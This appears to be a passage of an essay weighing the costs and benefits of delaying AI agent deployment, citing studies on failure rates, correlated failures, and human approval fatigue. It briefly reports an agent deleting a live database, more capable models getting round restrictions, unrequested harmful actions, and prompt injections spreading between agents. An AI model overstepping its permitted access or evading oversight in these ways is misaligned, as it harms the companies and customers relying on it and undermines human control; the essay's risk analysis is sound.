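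The choice of product may matter as much as waiting a year. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of 72 prompt injection attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models with an automatic check on their actions, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. Anthropic commissioned the test. OpenAI had released a new version of its check by the time the results came out, so the comparison may already be out of date.

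Attackers improve too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover agents, points out that a new model can greatly change the risks by giving agents new capabilities, even if the model has no flaw. A company's agent may resist last year's attacks but still fail more often if attackers can use a more capable model.

### Do losses grow as agents improve?

When agents become more capable, companies give them harder work, which usually requires more access. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. But it was also more capable than any earlier model and better at getting round restrictions, and people used it with more autonomy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss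 of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's comparison with mountain guides. A careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, presumably because clients hire the experienced one for harder climbs.

Some evidence suggests that people are giving agents more valuable work. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated each task's value from ads for similar freelance work and found that the typical value rose about 25% in seven months. At that rate it would rise about 47% in a year, close to the 50% increase in losses in the table.

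The value of a task is only a rough guide to how much harm a failure would do. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it deleted the live database. A company can also give an agent a $10,000 programming task without giving it access to anything customers use.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled almost a million actions that customers' agents had taken using Anthropic's models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and often couldn't see the rest of the customer's system. Even so, the figures suggest that most agent work in early 2026 could do little lasting harm.

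That may change as agents move into other kinds of work. Nearly half of the actions in the sample were in software engineering, where developers can usually undo a change to their code. No other industry, including finance and sales, accounted for more than a few per cent. A bank can't always recover a payment an agent has sent to the wrong account.

Of the three numbers, a company has the most control over the loss per failure. If it spends the year separating its backups from its live data and removing access its agents don't need, it could halve the average loss. In the invented example, expected harm would then fall to $10 million even if the agents failed as often as before. If the company only waits, it will get better agents, but they will still have access they don't need.

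The number of deployments is harder to predict. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025, so a company that has waited a year may feel behind and deploy agents in ten departments at once, when it would otherwise have started with two. I know of no study that measures how often this happens.

### Learning from use or learning from time

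The failure rate could fall while a company waits, because researchers and suppliers improve agents or because other users discover what goes wrong. But a company may learn some things only by using agents itself. Economists disagree about how fast to adopt largely because they make different assumptions about where this learning comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. The longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely people think one is, regardless of how many are using it. If a disaster does happen, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more powerful.

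Under these assumptions, society does best to adopt slowly at first and speed up as it becomes more confident. In the economists' example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology then can't stop using it. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth advantage is 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower for a faster-growing technology in this example because its potential damage grows faster too. If the damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

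These results give little support for waiting exactly one year. In this example, a year without a disaster only lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to about 19%. The long delays make sense because the feared disaster appears slowly and could do lasting damage across the economy. A coding agent's fault, however, may show up within weeks, and the company can often repair the damage.

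Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm by using the technology. In his two-period model, wider adoption in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm in time to stop using the technology in the second.

Suppose a technology brings benefits of $1 million a year and has a 35% chance of doing $4 million of damage a year. If everyone adopts it at once, the expected loss in the first year is $400,000 ($1 million − 0.35 × $4 million). But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, so everyone can stop if it is. There is a 65% chance that it isn't and they gain another $1 million, which makes the second year worth $650,000 on average. Adopting at once therefore produces an expected gain of $250,000 over the two years. I have ignored discounting, which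 Gans includes.

This works only if people can stop. If adoption were irreversible in the example, full adoption would lose $400,000 in each year on average. Gans compares the possibilities by asking whether the chance to learn should speed up adoption in the first period or slow it down:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists; often faster for pessimists |
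| People learn as time passes | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

If adoption is irreversible, an optimist (someone who expects the technology's benefits to exceed its damage) should hold back a little in case it proves harmful, while a pessimist who would otherwise adopt nothing may gain from trying a little. Acemoglu and Lensman's model belongs in the bottom right of the table. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn to use a technology safely, but leave this for future work.

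Both models concern what is best for society, not how much access a company should give an agent. But Gans's distinction between learning that comes with time and learning by use helps explain what hobbyists contribute. A company that waits can learn from other people's failures over time without using agents itself. For society, though, this is learning by use, because somebody had to run the agents that failed. If every company waited for the others, much of this information would never appear.

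Gans suggests that laboratory tests work best when laboratory conditions resemble the real world, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Both situations arise with agents. Aikido could reproduce the gym-booking failure on a mock website, and a company could test whether its agent will use a key it finds. But a brief test won't show how carefully employees check an agent's work after six months of daily use.

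People seem to learn some skills by using agents. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with about ten Claude Code sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. The experienced users may have learned to recognise when it was going wrong. They also let it work without approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. But individual users may not have changed, since those who kept using Claude Code may have been unusual from the start.

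A company that waits will therefore have better agents but less experienced users. Gans (2024) argues in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* for small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. In the invented example, 100 deployments with a 2% failure rate and losses capped at $50,000 per failure would have an expected harm of at most $100,000, compared with $20 million for the full deployment. Employees would gain experience, and the company would learn some of what goes wrong in its own systems.

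### Many companies failing at once

Some failures happen only when there are many large users, so neither a small trial nor thousands of hobbyists can reveal them. One cause is that many companies depend on the same model, which is why insurers fear thousands of claims at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 80% of the market for models that companies build applications on.

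The formula for expected harm doesn't capture this danger. If 1,000 deployments each have an independent 2% chance of failing in a year, about 20 will fail in a typical year and almost never more than 40. If they all depend on one model with a 2% annual chance of a fault that breaks every deployment, all 1,000 will fail in one year out of 50 on average, and none will fail in the others. The average is 20 failures a year in both cases, but the bad year brings a loss of $1 billion if each failure still costs $1 million. Each may well cost more, since the supplier's support staff can't help 1,000 customers at once and insurers may run out of money.

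Spreading risk across several suppliers may give companies less protection against simultaneous failures than they expect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar mistakes than two weaker models from the same company. If that also holds outside these simulations, which nobody has established, waiting for better models could make each agent safer but simultaneous failures more likely.

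The same thing can happen inside one company. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail together on the same input, so using one agent to check another may add little safety. Suppose a bank uses a second agent to check payments, and each agent misses 5% of fraudulent invoices. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.25% of fraudulent invoices will get past both, but if they always miss the same invoices, 5% will, the same as with one agent.

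*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that each agent in an organisation can look acceptably safe even when their combined risk is too high. A founder with one agent can't discover this, and neither can a company that approves its agents one by one. To see the combined risk, the company would have to estimate how much it could lose if all its agents failed in the same week.

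The evidence for this risk still comes mostly from simulations and from how the market is organised, but ordinary trading software gives some reason for concern. During the Flash Crash of 2010, trading programs that followed similar rules briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares.

### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

Companies could also suffer when agents that work well separately begin to affect each other. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models millions of people whose investments are managed with the help of agents built on a few AI models. When prices fall, many agents recommend selling. The sales push prices lower, and the agents detect even more risk and recommend selling again. Each recommendation may be reasonable for the individual client, and a test with one client would find nothing wrong.

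*Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats losses from dealings between agents, such as those of two banks, as a separate kind of risk from a fault in either agent. It also describes prompt injections that spread from agent to agent. An infected purchasing agent might include hostile instructions in a message to a supplier's sales agent, which then passes them on to the supplier's other customers.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that financial regulators already have tools for limiting failures that spread between firms, but designed those tools for human failures. It also warns that competing firms' agents may adopt similar strategies without any agreement between the firms, because the agents run on similar models and learned from much of the same data.

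Hobbyists have revealed a little about the risks of interactions between agents. The security flaw that Wiz found in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, showed that a malicious message could reach many agents at once, but not what would happen if those agents could also approve invoices or trade shares. Few companies let their agents do business with one another, so no one else has much experience of this either.

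### Reviewers who approve everything

Many of the companies that became more cautious in 2026 expected to keep requiring human approval. This may protect them much less than they think if employees get so many requests that they stop reading them. Claude Code users approve 97% of the actions it asks permission for. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

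Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the company replaced one ordinary permission request with an obviously dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after at least 50 requests.

Human approval can look more effective in a trial than it will be in normal use. A founder who checks five actions a day, or an employee in the first week of a pilot, may read every request, but an engineer who sees 100 a day may not. Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 requests a day, of which five are dangerous. If reviewers catch 5% of the dangerous ones, almost five a day will get through while the company believes that a person has checked everything.

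Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those, so adding a human reviewer would have made little difference. However, Anthropic sells the product that contains this check and chose the commands for the test. The testers were also working on an artificial project, where they had less reason to worry about deleting something than at their own company.

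Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison avoids the artificial project, but people who choose manual approval may be doing more dangerous work, which would skew the results. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

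People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them about something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some of the rejected plans were surely harmless but not what the user wanted. Even so, a company might get more from its reviewers by asking them to review one plan carefully instead of approving 80 commands.

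The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Hiring more reviewers can help, but a reviewer who sees only one step of a task may approve that step without knowing what came before. Some companies will need software that automatically stops an agent when it does something unusual.

The automatic check shows how lessons from early users reach later ones. Because so many people used Claude Code, Anthropic could see that they approved almost everything. It then made the check the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026. A company that starts now can benefit without first spending a year approving commands by habit, but only because earlier users did so.

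### What a delay is worth, and what it costs

Even if a company learns nothing while it waits, postponing a loss has some value. At an interest rate of 5%, an expected loss of $20 million a year from now equals a loss of about $19 million today. But the company also postpones the benefits. If each of its 1,000 deployments is worth $50,000 a year, the benefits total $50 million, and receiving them a year late costs about $2.4 million. The delay therefore makes the company about $1.4 million worse off, if it uses the agents for the same number of years either way.

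If the delay means the company uses agents for one year less, it costs much more, because it avoids $20 million of harm but gives up $50 million of benefits. Better models don't change this calculation if they arrive at the same time for everyone, since a company that starts immediately can also use them in its second year. Waiting makes sense if the agents would do more harm than good in the first year, or if starting now would commit the company to something it couldn't undo.

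A company can become committed to AI agents without making any irreversible decision. It might stop hiring junior staff, let its manual procedures go out of date and sign a five-year contract with a customer who expects instant service. If it then discovers a serious fault in its agents, it can switch them off within a minute but may need a year to replace them. The precautionary argument in Acemoglu and Lensman's model applies much more strongly to this company than to one that could return to its old methods next week.

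Waiting can also be valuable because it lets a company decide after it learns whether the failure rate has fallen. Suppose each deployment is worth only $15,000 a year, so starting now would bring $15 million in benefits and $20 million in expected harm each year. The company thinks there is an even chance that the failure rate will halve within a year. If it does, the company can start with an expected gain of $5 million a year, and if it doesn't, the company can keep waiting.

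Caution also slows work after deployment. Anthropic reports that business users of the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes than those who approve actions manually. Some of that difference may arise because more productive programmers choose the automatic check. But if the check causes even a fifth of it, a company with 1,000 programmers who approve everything by hand loses the equivalent of about 50 programmers' work and apparently gains little safety.

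The company that decides how long to wait may not be the one that suffers the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, businesses adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage it does to others. If a company expects $15 million in benefits and $20 million in harm, but half of the harm would fall on its customers and strangers, starting now would gain the company $5 million and leave everyone together, including the company, $5 million worse off. The stranger who lost a place at the gym had no say in whether Andrew Bird waited for a safer agent.

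Delaying every deployment is usually a poor choice for a company with many possible uses for agents. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 deployments involve payments or customer records and account for $15 million of the expected $20 million in harm. If each deployment is worth $50,000, delaying only those 100 would give up $5 million in benefits and avoid $15 million in harm. Delaying the other 900 as well would give up another $45 million to avoid $5 million. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a similar rule can help society when regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry. The rule keeps the new technology out of the industries where it could do the most damage until it has proved reasonably safe, and lets companies in other industries decide whether to use it.
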